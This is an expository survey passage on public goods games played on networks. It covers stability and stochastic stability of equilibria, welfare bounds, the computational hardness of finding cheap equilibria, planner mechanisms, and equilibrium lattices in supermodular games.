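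A player with no help would raise effort until the next unit is worth only its cost, where b′(e) = c. Let that amount be one unit. A player whose neighbours provide less than one unit makes up the difference, and a player whose neighbours provide at least one unit does nothing. The best response is therefore

max{0, 1 − total effort of i's neighbours}.

The specialised equilibria, in which every effort is 1 or 0, have the same contributors as the equilibria of the best-shot game. Players can also share the effort in equilibrium on some networks. Two linked players can divide one unit in any way, such as 0.3 and 0.7. On a cycle of four players, everyone can provide a third of a unit, because each player's two neighbours then provide the other two thirds. But a star with four leaves has only the two specialised equilibria.

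Bramoullé and Kranton test an equilibrium's stability by changing everyone's effort slightly and then letting all players repeatedly move to their best responses. The equilibrium is stable if efforts return to it after every small enough change. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) states the resulting theorem that an equilibrium is stable if and only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours.

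Two contributors are enough because together they provide two units where a free rider needs only one. If both cut back slightly, the free rider still has more than enough and stays at zero. The contributors then get no help, so they go back to full effort. With only one contributor, any cut leaves the free rider short. The free rider makes up the difference, so the contributor no longer has a reason to return to full effort.

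On the star, the leaves' equilibrium passes the test because the hub has four contributing neighbours, while the hub's equilibrium fails because each leaf has only one. Suppose the hub's effort slips from 1 to 0.99, and the leaves and the hub then revise in turn, starting with the leaves. Each leaf raises its effort to 0.01. The hub gets 0.04 from the leaves and cuts its effort to 0.96, so the leaves go up to 0.04 each. The hub then drops to 0.84, to 0.36 and finally to zero, and the leaves end up at full effort. If everyone revises at once, as Bramoullé and Kranton assume, efforts keep changing and never return to the hub's equilibrium.

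Equal sharing on the cycle of four is unstable for a similar reason. If two opposite players each raise their effort by 0.01, the other two each cut theirs by 0.02. The first two then raise theirs to 0.04 above the starting level, and the changes keep growing until the first two provide all the effort.

When links run one way, having two contributors for each free rider is still enough for stability, but Huang and colleagues show that it is no longer necessary. If x serves y and nobody serves x, then x returns to full effort after any disturbance, whatever y does, and y returns to free riding. Shared-effort equilibria remain unstable. For example, on the one-way cycle of three players, the only equilibrium has everyone at half effort. If one player does slightly more, the next does slightly less and the one after that slightly more, so the deviation travels round the cycle without dying out.

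### When equilibria form a continuum

Many networks have no equilibrium that passes the two-neighbour test. The simplest is a pair of linked players. If they share the effort as 0.3 and 0.7 and a disturbance moves them to 0.31 and 0.69, they are in a new equilibrium and nothing pushes them back. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, object that such a test is too strict. When equilibria form a continuum, each has others arbitrarily close to it, so none can attract all the points around it, though the continuum as a whole still might.

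This matters because continua are the usual case. Bervoets and Faure show that a continuum exists whenever two specialised equilibria have the same number of contributors and share all but one of them. The two players who swap roles are necessarily neighbours, and gradually moving effort from one to the other keeps everybody in equilibrium. They checked every connected network of four to ten players, counting networks of the same shape once.

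| Players | Connected networks | Networks that meet the condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 112 | 93 | 83% |
| 8 | 11,117 | 10,646 | 96% |
| 10 | 11,716,571 | 11,653,418 | 99.5% |

These are lower bounds, because some networks have a continuum of equilibria without meeting the condition. On a cycle of six, for instance, the players' efforts can be a, b, 1 − a − b, a, b, 1 − a − b in order, although no two specialised equilibria differ in just one contributor. Bervoets and Faure suspect that the share tends to 100% as networks grow, but they could not prove it.

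They therefore ask which connected sets of equilibria are stable, in the sense that efforts starting anywhere near the set move towards it. In their model, all players adjust gradually towards their best responses instead of jumping there. Their theorem is that a connected set is stable if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It contains at least one specialised equilibrium and every equilibrium that a continuous path of equilibria connects to it.
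- In each specialised equilibrium in the set, the free riders who depend on the same single contributor are all neighbours of one another.

The second condition concerns how a contributor's dependants react when the contributor cuts effort. If a contributor with two dependants provides 0.01 less and the dependants are not linked, each of them provides 0.01 more. The contributor then receives 0.02 and cuts back further, as the hub did on the star. If the dependants are linked, they provide the missing 0.01 between them, so the contributor receives only 0.01 and has no reason to cut further.

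The six connected networks of four players show how much the results depend on the question. The second column below follows Rosenkranz and Weitzel, and the third applies Bervoets and Faure's theorem.

| Network | Equilibria that pass the two-neighbour test | Stable connected sets |
|---|---|---|
| Line | None | One, containing every equilibrium |
| Star | The leaves contribute | The same equilibrium |
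| Cycle | Either pair of opposite players contributes | The same two equilibria, each on its own |
| Triangle with a fourth player linked to one corner | None | One: the fourth player makes full effort, and the two corners not linked to that player share one unit |
| Cycle with one diagonal | The two players who are not linked contribute | The same equilibrium |
| Complete | None | One, containing every division of one unit |

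A single equilibrium is stable in Bervoets and Faure's sense if and only if it passes the two-neighbour test. Continua of equilibria can also be stable in their sense, whereas the earlier test rejects all of them.

Bervoets and Faure also show that every network has at least one stable set, because any connected set of equilibria that contains a maximum independent set is stable. If two unlinked free riders depended only on the same contributor, replacing that contributor with the two of them would give an independent set larger than the maximum, which is impossible. The other specialised equilibria in the connected set can't have such a pair either, because total effort is the same throughout the set and so they all have equally many contributors.

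However, a stable set need not contain a maximum independent set. Bervoets and Faure give an example with eight players and five specialised equilibria, one with four contributors and four with three. The equilibrium with four contributors is isolated and stable. Two of the others, in which players 1, 2 and 3 or players 1, 2 and 8 contribute, lie on a continuum that is also stable. The remaining two, in which players 6, 7 and 8 or players 5, 6 and 8 contribute, lie on a continuum that is not stable. When 6, 7 and 8 contribute, players 3 and 4 both depend on 8 alone and are not linked to each other. If 8 contributes less, 3 and 4 can both start contributing, which leads towards the four-contributor equilibrium, in which 3, 4, 6 and 7 contribute.

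Networks often have more than one stable set. Of the ten-player networks, 68% have exactly one and the rest have between two and six, so the theorem reduces the number of possible outcomes but does not always identify a single one.

The result also depends on players not all making large changes at once. If two linked players each provide 0.6 and respond to each other simultaneously, they alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 and never reach the continuum of equilibria. Bervoets and Faure find the same stable sets when players revise in turn or in small enough steps, but not necessarily when everyone makes large moves together. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2011) also uses gradual adjustment, and stability there depends on the network's eigenvalues when a neighbour's effort is only a partial substitute.

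### Large mistakes

If the good is all or nothing, players cannot make small changes in effort. A commuter, for example, either takes a car to work or does not. A mistake is then a complete switch between contributing and not contributing, and one such switch can move the players to a different equilibrium. If mistakes keep happening, no equilibrium lasts forever, but players may spend far more time in some than in others.

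Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability for this kind of problem in 1990. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time players spend in it does not go to zero as the chance of mistakes goes to zero. If a mistake has a small probability ε, k mistakes in the same period have a probability of roughly ε^k. As ε shrinks, a move between equilibria that needs three mistakes becomes far rarer than one that needs two, so stochastic stability depends on how many mistakes each move needs.

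*Stochastic stability in best shot network games* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2012) applied this idea to the best-shot game. Their working paper illustrates it with the five commuters described earlier, where either Ann and Eve drive or Bob, Cindy and Dan do. Suppose the only possible mistake is that a driver's car breaks down.

If Ann and Eve are the drivers and Ann's car breaks down, Bob, Cindy and Dan can still ride with Eve. Ann is stuck, since she doesn't know Eve, but nobody else has a reason to change, and Ann drives again once her car is repaired. Bob, Cindy and Dan need to take their own cars only if both Ann's and Eve's break down. If Bob, Cindy and Dan are the drivers instead, Ann and Eve need to drive only if all three cars break down, because each of them can ride with any one of the three.

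If each car breaks down on 1% of days, two particular cars break down together about once in 10,000 days and three about once in a million. The commuters therefore leave the two-car equilibrium much more easily than they return to it. As breakdowns become rarer, the share of time they spend in the three-car equilibrium approaches 100%.

The same holds on every network with two-way links. If the only mistake is to stop contributing, the stochastically stable equilibria are exactly those with the most contributors. To move from equilibrium A to equilibrium B, everyone who contributes in A but not in B has to stop by mistake, because a contributor wants to stop only if a neighbour contributes, and no neighbour will start while the contributor is still contributing. Once all these players have stopped, those who contribute only in B want to start, so no more mistakes are needed.

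Moving from A to B therefore takes one mistake for each player who contributes in A but not in B. Players who contribute in both don't affect the comparison between the two directions, so leaving the equilibrium with more contributors always takes more mistakes than the reverse move, by exactly the difference in the number of contributors.

With more than two equilibria, there may be many indirect routes between them. For each equilibrium, Boncinelli and Pin look for the set of moves that leads there from all the others, directly or in stages, with the fewest mistakes in total. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if no other has a lower total. If an equilibrium has fewer contributors than the maximum, its set includes moves that lead to it from an equilibrium with the most contributors. Reversing those moves gives a set that leads to the equilibrium with the most contributors instead.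 The reversed moves need fewer mistakes, so that equilibrium has the lower total.

This prediction can be very precise. Boncinelli and Pin's network of twenty players with four links each has 132 equilibria, but only one, with eight contributors, is stochastically stable. On a network of separate triangles, every equilibrium has the same number of contributors, so all are stochastically stable.

The theorem describes the limit as mistakes become extremely rare on a given network. In a network of 1,000 players where each contributor fails 1% of the time, several contributors are likely to fail in the same period, so the limit may not predict well what would happen.

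### Mistakes in the other direction

A player can also contribute by mistake, for example by forgetting the offer of a lift and taking the car. If this is the only kind of mistake, every equilibrium is stochastically stable. Each step in the chain of forced starts described earlier needs only one mistaken contribution, and such chains lead from any equilibrium to any other. The lowest total number of mistakes is therefore the same for every equilibrium, with one mistake for each of the other equilibria.

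When both mistakes can happen, which equilibria are stochastically stable depends on how likely each mistake is. Boncinelli and Pin let a contributor stop by mistake with probability ε and a free rider start by mistake with probability ε^m, so one mistaken start is as likely as m mistaken stops. If m is at most 1, mistaken starts are at least as likely as mistaken stops, and every equilibrium is stochastically stable. If m is at least the largest degree in the network, only the equilibria with the most contributors are stochastically stable.

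The largest degree matters because one player who starts contributing by mistake can make all of their contributing neighbours stop. One mistaken start can therefore have the same effect as several breakdowns, but never more than the player has neighbours. Once a mistaken start is as rare as a number of breakdowns equal to the largest degree happening together, it is no longer an easier way to move between equilibria.

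One mistaken start is enough to move the commuters from either equilibrium to the other. If Bob drives by mistake, Ann and Eve can stop driving and ride with Bob, so Cindy and Dan have to drive. If Ann drives by mistake, Bob, Cindy and Dan stop driving and Eve starts. The table gives the difficulty of each move, measured in breakdowns.

| Difficulty of a mistaken start (m) | From two cars to three | From three cars to two | Stochastically stable |
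|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Three cars only |
| 3 or more | 2 | 3 | Three cars only |

The switch comes at m = 2, although the largest degree is 3. When m is between 1 and the largest degree, which equilibria survive depends on the network. On the star with four leaves, the switch comes at m = 1, because a single breakdown is enough to leave the hub's equilibrium, while leaving the leaves' equilibrium takes either four breakdowns or a mistaken start by the hub.

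### How the tests compare

The table compares the tests on three networks. The last two columns give the results of stochastic stability for different mistakes.

| Network | Who contributes | Two-neighbour test | In a stable connected set | Only mistaken stops | Both mistakes equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Hub | Fails | No | Not stable | Stable |
| Star | Leaves | Passes | Yes | Stable | Stable |
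| Linked pair | Either player | Fails | Yes | Stable | Stable |
| Commuters | Ann and Eve | Passes | Yes | Not stable | Stable |
| Commuters | Bob, Cindy and Dan | Passes | Yes | Stable | Stable |

The tests give the most consistent results for the equilibria with the most contributors. These equilibria always belong to a stable connected set, and they are stochastically stable in every case that Boncinelli and Pin's theorems cover. They can fail the two-neighbour test, as on the linked pair, but only when they are part of a continuum. On the star, the leaves' equilibrium therefore does well on every test, even though its total contribution cost is higher than that of the hub's equilibrium.

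The potential explains much of this agreement. Bervoets and Faure use a version of it for continuous effort, and its value at any equilibrium is half the total effort. Their stable sets are the sets where it reaches a local maximum. When the only mistakes are mistaken stops, the stochastically stable equilibria are the global maxima of Φ. The commuters' two-car equilibrium is a local maximum but not a global one, so it survives small changes in effort but not repeated breakdowns.

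Whether equilibria with fewer contributors survive depends on which mistakes people make. Boncinelli and Pin cite a 1996 result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that the choice of mistakes can change which equilibria are stochastically stable. They see this as useful because in a particular application there may be good reasons to expect one mistake more than the other, though critics often treat it as a weakness, since a suitable choice can support almost any equilibrium. Contributing, unlike not contributing, often takes effort and working equipment. In car sharing, for example, cars break down more often than people drive to work by accident, so Boncinelli and Pin expect the equilibrium with the most cars on the road.

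## What best-shot equilibria cost, and how links change the cost

In every pure equilibrium of a best-shot game, every player has access to the good, because a player without it would contribute. Each of the n players therefore gets a benefit of 1 and each contributor pays c, so

welfare = n − c × (number of contributors).

The formula fails if players randomise, because some may then go without the good. On a complete network of five players with c = 0.5, welfare is 4.5 in every pure equilibrium but averages 2.5 when all five randomise.

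### The optimum, the best equilibrium and the worst

A planner who could choose everyone's action would also serve everyone, because making an unserved player contribute costs c and adds a benefit of at least 1. The planner's optimum is therefore a smallest dominating set. Unlike contributors in equilibrium, its members may be linked to one another. The best equilibrium is a smallest maximal independent set, and the worst is a maximum independent set.

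If the largest degree in the network is d, the worst equilibrium has at most d times as many contributors as the optimum, and a star reaches this limit. The bound holds because each contributor in the optimum serves at most d neighbours. In any equilibrium, either that player contributes and none of these neighbours do, or the player does not and at most all of them do. The loss in welfare is smaller, because every player gets at least 1 − c in equilibrium and at most 1 in the optimum.

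Deligkas and colleagues made the same comparison for one-way networks in which each contributor can serve at most k others. If a pure equilibrium exists, the worst one can have up to k + 1 times as many contributors as the optimum. For k = 1, the best equilibrium always matches the optimum. For larger k, it can have about k times as many, with the exact limit between k and k + 1/(k + 1).

In one of their examples, k is 2 and seven players form a tree. The player at the top can serve two others, each of whom can serve two more. Three contributors, the top player and the two in the middle, are enough to serve everyone. But nobody can serve the top player, who therefore contributes in any equilibrium. The middle two then free ride, and all four players at the bottom have to contribute, so the only equilibrium has five contributors.

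### Why every pure equilibrium is Pareto efficient

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Komarovsky and colleagues showed that every pure equilibrium of the best-shot game is Pareto efficient, even one with far too many contributors.

This is because free riders already get 1, the highest possible payoff, so only a contributor could gain. A contributor gains only if it stops contributing and a neighbour contributes instead. In equilibrium, all of a contributor's neighbours are free riders, so the payoff of whichever neighbour took over would fall from 1 to 1 − c.

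Pareto efficiency is a weak standard here. On a star, the equilibrium in which only the hub contributes has higher welfare than the one in which only the leaves do, but switching to it from the leaves' equilibrium is not a Pareto improvement, because the hub becomes worse off.

### When the best equilibrium is also the optimum

Robert Allan and Renu Laskar proved in 1978 that the smallest dominating set and the smallest maximal independent set have the same size if, among any three neighbours of a player, at least two are linked to each other. Lines, cycles and complete networks all meet this condition.

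The proof turns an optimum into an equilibrium by swapping contributors. Suppose two contributors in a smallest dominating set, u and v, are neighbours. Since u already covers v, the planner could drop v unless some non-contributors depend on v alone. These dependants are not linked to u, and they must all be linked to each other, because two unlinked dependants and u would be three mutually unlinked neighbours of v, which the condition rules out.

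All of v's dependants are therefore linked to one another, so any one of them can contribute in v's place and serve the rest. The replacement has no contributing neighbours, so the swap removes at least one link between contributors while leaving their number unchanged. Repeating the swap until no two contributors are linked gives an equilibrium that costs no more than the optimum.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A star with five leaves violates it, yet the outcome in which only the hub contributes is both the optimum and the best equilibrium.

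### Two stars and one new link

Galeotti and colleagues use two stars with five leaves each to show how a new link can reduce welfare. While the stars are separate, only the two hubs contribute in the best equilibrium. All twelve players have the good and each hub bears the cost c, so welfare is 12 − 2c.

If a link joins the two hubs, they cannot both contribute in equilibrium, because each would rather rely on the other. When one hub stops contributing, it saves c, but its five leaves must then contribute themselves. There are now six contributors, and welfare is 12 − 6c. In the only other kind of equilibrium, all ten leaves contribute and welfare is 12 − 10c.

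Maximum welfare is still 12 − 2c, with both hubs contributing. If c = 0.5, welfare is 11 at the optimum, 9 in the best equilibrium and 7 in the worst.

A link between one hub and a leaf of the other star does not cause this harm, because the leaf is already free riding and both hubs can keep contributing. The table gives the number of contributors for each kind of link between the stars.

| New link | Optimum | Possible numbers in equilibrium |
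|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2, 6 or 10 |
| Hub to hub | 2 | 6 or 10 |
| Hub to the other star's leaf | 2 | 2, 5, 6 or 10 |
| Leaf to leaf | 2 | 2, 6 or 9 |

### When a new link hurts

Adding a link can make the best equilibrium worse, but not the optimum or the worst equilibrium. The optimum can't get worse because contributors who served everyone before the change still do. The worst equilibrium can't get worse because any set of players with no links among them after the change had none before it.

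An equilibrium survives a new link unless the link joins two contributors. In that case one of them stops contributing, and its dependants, the players who had no other contributing neighbour, need a new contributor. If there is only one dependant, or all the dependants are linked to one another, a single replacement is enough and the number of contributors does not rise. The best equilibrium therefore gets worse only if, in every equilibrium with the fewest contributors, the link joins two contributors who each have at least two dependants not linked to each other. The two hubs are an example.

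A new link can reduce the number of contributors in the best equilibrium by at most one, but it can increase that number without any fixed limit. The reduction is limited because, if the link is removed from the best equilibrium of the new network, at most one player loses the good, and that player can start contributing without disturbing anyone else. The increase can be large when the link joins the hubs of two stars. If each star has m leaves, the smallest number of contributors rises from 2 to m + 1.

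Whether the players suffer this loss depends on which equilibrium they were in. If all ten leaves were contributing, a link between the hubs would change nothing.

### When free riders gain from extra contributors

In the continuous game of Bramoullé and Kranton, more contributors can raise welfare. Here b is again the benefit from total effort in the neighbourhood, and c is the cost per unit. A free rider with two contributing neighbours gets b(2), which is more than b(1). In a specialised equilibrium, welfare is therefore

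n·b(1) − c × (number of contributors) + the sum over free riders of [b(number of contributing neighbours) − b(1)].

The last term is absent from the best-shot game, where contributors beyond the first add nothing.

In equilibrium on a cycle of six players, either two opposite players contribute or every other player does. With two contributors, each free rider has one contributing neighbour, and welfare is 6b(1) − 2c. With three, each free rider has two contributing neighbours, and welfare is 3b(1) + 3b(2) − 3c. Welfare is higher with three contributors if b(2) − b(1) is more than c/3. Since players stop at one unit, b(2) − b(1) is below c, but it can be above or below c/3.

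Bramoullé and Kranton found that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors have links to many people. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, worked out the two extremes, using a measure of how quickly extra units lose their value:

σ = (b(n) − b(1)) / (c(n − 1)).

This is the average value of each unit after the first, as a fraction of its cost, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

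When σ is close to 0, extra units are worth almost nothing, and the welfare of specialised equilibria approaches n·b(1) − c × (number of contributors), as in the best-shot game. When σ is close to 1, each extra unit is worth almost c to everyone it reaches. Welfare then approaches

n(b(1) − c) + c × (sum of the contributors' degrees).

The best equilibrium in that case is the one whose contributors have the most links in total, however many contributors there are. On the cycle of six, the equilibrium with three contributors is better than the one with two, because its contributors have six links in total rather than four. Pandit and Kulkarni proved that in this limit no equilibrium with shared effort does better than the best specialised one.

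The result is less clear-cut when σ is close to 0, because sharing can reduce the total cost. Equal sharing on the cycle of four is unstable but costs 4c/3 in total, compared with 2c for two opposite contributors. Pandit and Kulkarni found that on networks without cycles, some specialised equilibrium always has the lowest cost. On some of these networks, including the line of four, all equilibria cost the same, but only specialised ones achieve the highest equilibrium welfare.

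Players with links can always do better than in equilibrium, unlike in the best-shot game. A contributor stops when a little more effort would bring that player only as much benefit as it costs, ignoring the benefit to neighbours. If the contributor did slightly more and a free-riding neighbour added a little effort in return, both would gain.

A link between two contributors can therefore raise or lower welfare. Bramoullé and Kranton describe the two effects as better access to the good and weaker incentives to provide it. In the two-star example, as before, linking the hubs leads one of them to stop contributing and its five leaves to start, which raises the total cost by 4c. But the hub that stops now benefits from six units, five from its leaves and one from the other hub. The link lowers the highest equilibrium welfare if b(6) − b(1) is less than 4c and raises it if the difference is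 between 4c and its upper limit of 5c.

### How hard it is to find the cheapest equilibrium

Finding a best-shot equilibrium with the fewest contributors and finding the planner's optimum are both NP-hard, so no known method solves either quickly on every network. But the two problems differ greatly in how well fast methods can approximate them.

A simple way to approximate the optimum is to repeatedly choose the player who would serve the most people still without the good. If the largest degree is d, this uses at most 1 + ln(d + 1) times the minimum number of contributors. With d = 20, that upper bound is about four times the minimum.

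No comparable guarantee is possible for finding the equilibrium with the fewest contributors. Magnús Halldórsson proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find one within a factor of n^(1−ε) of that minimum, for any fixed ε above 0. Since no equilibrium has more than n contributors, this rules out almost any useful guarantee.

A network built from a logical formula shows why the problem is hard. Each variable has two linked players, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause has K further players, each linked to the players for the statements that would satisfy the clause. If the formula can be true, choosing the right player from each pair links every other player to a contributor, so an equilibrium needs only one contributor per variable. If the formula cannot be true, every equilibrium has some clause with no contributor among the players for its statements, and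 all K of that clause's players have to contribute. Deciding whether the network has an equilibrium with few contributors, or only equilibria with very many, would therefore settle whether the formula can be true.

The planner would not face this problem, because both players in every pair could contribute. That serves everyone with two contributors per variable, whatever the formula. As with the two linked hubs, equilibrium is costly because linked players cannot both contribute.

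These results concern the number of contributors. Welfare is easier to approximate, because any equilibrium achieves at least a share 1 − c of the optimum. Yang and Wang studied a more general contribution game, in which maximising either total welfare or the payoff of the worst-off player is NP-hard in general. They gave fast methods for both problems on networks close enough to trees.

### Paying players to try a different equilibrium

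A planner may not know the network at all. Dall'Asta and colleagues designed a mechanism for a planner who sees only who contributes. It uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Starting from any equilibrium, each round t = 1, 2, 3, … has four steps:

1. The planner picks a free rider at random and pays that player to contribute.
2. The other players revise one at a time until they reach a new equilibrium.
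3. The planner counts the contributors. If there are no more than before, the new equilibrium stays.
4. If there are k more than before, the new equilibrium stays with probability t^(−εk), where ε is a positive constant. Otherwise the planner uses payments to restore the old one.

On a star where the leaves contribute, the hub is the only free rider, so one round leads to the equilibrium where only the hub contributes. On other networks, the players may first have to pass through equilibria with more contributors. The mechanism allows this often at first and less often as t grows.

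Dall'Asta and colleagues proved that if ε is below 1/(NΔ), the process ends with probability 1 at an equilibrium with the fewest contributors. Here N is the number of equilibria and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of contributors. The proof uses the fact that forced starts can lead from any equilibrium to any other.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite time, and the safe values of ε are very small. For the paper's equal-degree network of 20 players, N is 128 and Δ is 4, so ε must be below 1/512. Even at 1/512, the planner would still accept one extra contributor 97% of the time after a million rounds. That probability would not fall to one half until round 2^512, a 155-digit number.

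A larger ε is faster but can leave the players in a trap, an equilibrium that has more contributors than necessary but can't be improved by forcing any one player to start contributing. Dall'Asta and colleagues tested values from 10 to 1,000 times the safe limit on 100 networks of 20 players. Half the networks had four links per player and half were scale-free. On the four-link networks, at least half the runs found an equilibrium with the fewest possible contributors, even at the fastest setting. Almost 28% of the equilibria on these networks were traps, but most of the traps had close to the minimum number of contributors. On the scale-free networks only 6% were traps, but some had many more contributors than necessary, and the fast version did much worse.

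### Payments between neighbours

Annealing can at best find the lowest-cost equilibrium, which is still 4c short of the optimum when the two hubs are linked. Komarovsky and colleagues proved that side payments between players can stabilize an outcome with the highest possible welfare.

For example, suppose each of a hub's five leaves promises to pay it c/5 if it contributes. The payments cover the hub's cost, so it no longer gains by relying on the other hub. If one leaf withheld its share, the hub would stop contributing and that leaf would have to provide the good itself at cost c, so no leaf gains by refusing. This works only if the hub and leaves can make and keep these promises.

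In *Incentive-based search for efficient equilibria of the public goods game*, Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues extended this work to a general version in which players gain more when several neighbours contribute. They showed that this version is also a potential game, so players who revise one at a time still reach an equilibrium.

A government could pay contributors out of taxes instead. In *Welfare targeting in networks*, Allouch and King (2021) found that a scheme of taxes and subsidies for public goods on a network affects each consumer only through its effect on that consumer's neighbourhood. A planner therefore has to consider who is linked to whom as well as who receives the money.

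### Changing the links

A planner who can remove links can make the optimum an equilibrium by choosing a smallest dominating set and cutting every link between its members. Each non-contributor then still has a contributing neighbour, and no contributor has one. For the two stars, cutting the link between the hubs is enough. Moving one end of that link from a hub to one of its leaves also works, and it keeps the two stars connected.

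Cutting links also avoids much of the computational difficulty. The planner can use the simple method above to find a dominating set and then cut the links within it, which gives an equilibrium with at most 1 + ln(d + 1) times the optimal number of contributors. If the planner cannot cut links, no fast method can guarantee a similar bound.

Dall'Asta and colleagues note that a planner who could easily redesign the network would make it resemble a star. This is unrealistic in many applications. For example, a planner can't easily change which towns are close to each other. The planner may also have to guide players to the right equilibrium, because a star has one equilibrium in which only the center contributes and another in which all the leaves do.

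### Learned search

If the planner knows the network, a computer can search for an equilibrium with a low total cost before anyone is paid to change. In *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021) built equilibria one contributor at a time, as in the simple procedure that shows an equilibrium always exists. Before each choice, their program tried many random ways of completing the set of contributors and used the results to decide which options to explore further. They then trained a neural network to imitate the program's choices.

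The methods were tested on networks of 15 to 100 players. The table gives average welfare per player when each player's cost of contributing is 0.5, so higher welfare means fewer contributors.

| Method | Networks with a few hubs | Networks with random links | Small-world networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players revise on their own | 0.691 | 0.866 | 0.779 |
| Best-connected players first | 0.779 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
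| Side payments | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.791 |
| Annealing | 0.794 | 0.903 | 0.813 |
| Tree search | 0.795 | 0.910 | 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.795 | 0.908 | 0.828 |

With equal costs, tree search was only slightly better than annealing. On the networks with a few hubs, both reduced the share of players who contribute from about 62% to 41%. Tree search had a larger advantage when costs differed between players, because who contributes then matters as well as how many do. On small-world networks, tree search reached 0.876 and annealing 0.817. The neural network came within 0.5% of tree search or did better, and on the largest networks it was about a thousand times faster.

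Darvariu and colleagues did not compare their methods with integer-programming software, which can often find the exact minimum on networks of this size. Later work on the related problem of finding a maximum independent set raised doubts about what such neural networks learn. In 2022, Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi showed that a simple greedy method outperformed a recent neural network on that problem. That year, Maximilian Böther and colleagues found that replacing the trained network in another tree search with random numbers did not make the results worse.

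A good search method identifies who should contribute, but the planner still needs payments or some other way to move the players to that equilibrium.

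## Why supermodular games always have equilibria, and how these are ordered

A supermodular game always has at least one pure equilibrium, whatever the network and the direction of its links, whereas a best-shot game with one-way links may have none. When players have two actions, a simple procedure finds both the least equilibrium, in which each player takes the lowest action they take in any equilibrium, and the greatest, in which each takes the highest.

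### Starting low and starting high

Suppose that nobody acts at first, and that players who would gain by acting then start to act, one at a time. Each new active player can only make acting more attractive to the others, so nobody who has started wants to stop. Each player therefore changes at most once, and the process ends after at most n changes. Nobody then wants to start or stop, so the players are in equilibrium.

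This is the least equilibrium, meaning that everyone who acts in it also acts in every other equilibrium. Let E be the set of active players in another equilibrium, and suppose that the process led somebody outside E to act. When the first such player started, only members of E were active. That player would gain at least as much from acting when all of E is active, so E could not be an equilibrium.

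Starting with everybody active and letting players stop leads to the greatest equilibrium, by the same argument in reverse. The order in which players revise does not affect where either process ends. (A player who is indifferent stays put.)

For example, take a line of five players. Player 1 always acts, players 2 and 4 need one active neighbour to act, and players 3 and 5 need two. If everyone starts inactive, player 1 acts and player 2 follows. Player 3 then has only one active neighbour, so the process ends with players 1 and 2 acting, which is the least equilibrium. If everyone starts active, only player 5 stops, because player 5 has just one neighbour. Players 1 to 4 keep acting, which is the greatest equilibrium.

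The argument uses only the fact that a player's gain from acting never falls when others start to act, so it also holds when links run one way. For example, suppose three players form a one-way cycle and each acts exactly when the player before them does. There are then two equilibria, one in which everybody acts and one in which nobody does.

### Lattices and Tarski's theorem

The general result, for any number of actions, relies on lattices. One list of actions is above another if no player's action is lower in it. Some lists are not comparable, such as one where only player 1 acts and one where only player 2 acts. The lowest list above both, called their join, is the one where only players 1 and 2 act, and the highest list below both, called their meet, is the one where nobody acts.

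A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a join and a meet, and it is complete if every subset has both. The pairs of numbers that add up to at most 1 do not form a lattice, because no such pair is above both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

In 1955 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that every monotone function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, an element that the function leaves unchanged. A function is monotone if raising the input never lowers the output. The fixed points also form a complete lattice, so there is a least and a greatest fixed point.

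Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, give a short proof that a monotone function f on lists of k whole numbers, each between 1 and L, has a fixed point, meaning a list that f leaves unchanged. They apply f repeatedly, starting from the lowest list, (1, …, 1). The first application cannot lower any number, and because f is monotone, later applications cannot either. Each step therefore raises at least one number until the list stops changing, which takes at most k(L − 1) steps.

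In a game, f maps each list of actions to the players' best responses. Its fixed points are the equilibria, and strategic complements make it monotone. If players have several best responses, we can define f with each player's highest one to find the greatest equilibrium, or with the lowest to find the least.

Topkis proved in 1979 that a player's highest and lowest best responses never fall when others choose higher actions, and concluded that a least and a greatest pure equilibrium exist. Vives and Vravosinos credit Vives (1985, 1990) and Lin Zhou (1994) with showing that all the equilibria form a complete lattice.

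### What the extreme equilibria say about learning

The least and greatest equilibria also limit what players can rationally choose out of equilibrium. A player never gains by choosing less than the lowest best response to everyone else's lowest actions. Once all players rule out those choices, the lowest remaining actions are higher, so players can rule out more. Milgrom and Roberts proved that repeating this elimination from below leads to the least equilibrium, and that the same process from above leads to the greatest. All mixed equilibria lie between the two.

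They also proved that players' choices eventually stay within these bounds under many kinds of learning, including best-response dynamics, Bayesian learning and fictitious play (where players respond to how often others have chosen each action). In the line of five, players 1 and 2 will therefore end up acting and player 5 will not. Only the choices of players 3 and 4 remain uncertain.

The bounds are more useful when they are closer together. On the star where players need two active neighbours, the two extreme equilibria coincide, so all these processes lead to nobody acting. If nobody acting and everybody acting are both equilibria, the bounds do not rule out any outcome.

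### A tree with four equilibria

In *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, Neary (2026) works through a six-player network where the bounds rule out nothing, although other methods are informative. Players 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5 form a line in that order, and player 3 is linked only to player 2. A player acts when more than 60% of their neighbours do. Players 1, 3 and 5 therefore copy their only neighbour, players 4 and 6 need both of their neighbours to act, and player 2 needs at least two of its three.

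The game has four equilibria:

- nobody acts;
- players 2, 3, 4 and 5 act;
- players 1, 2, 3 and 6 act;
- everybody acts.

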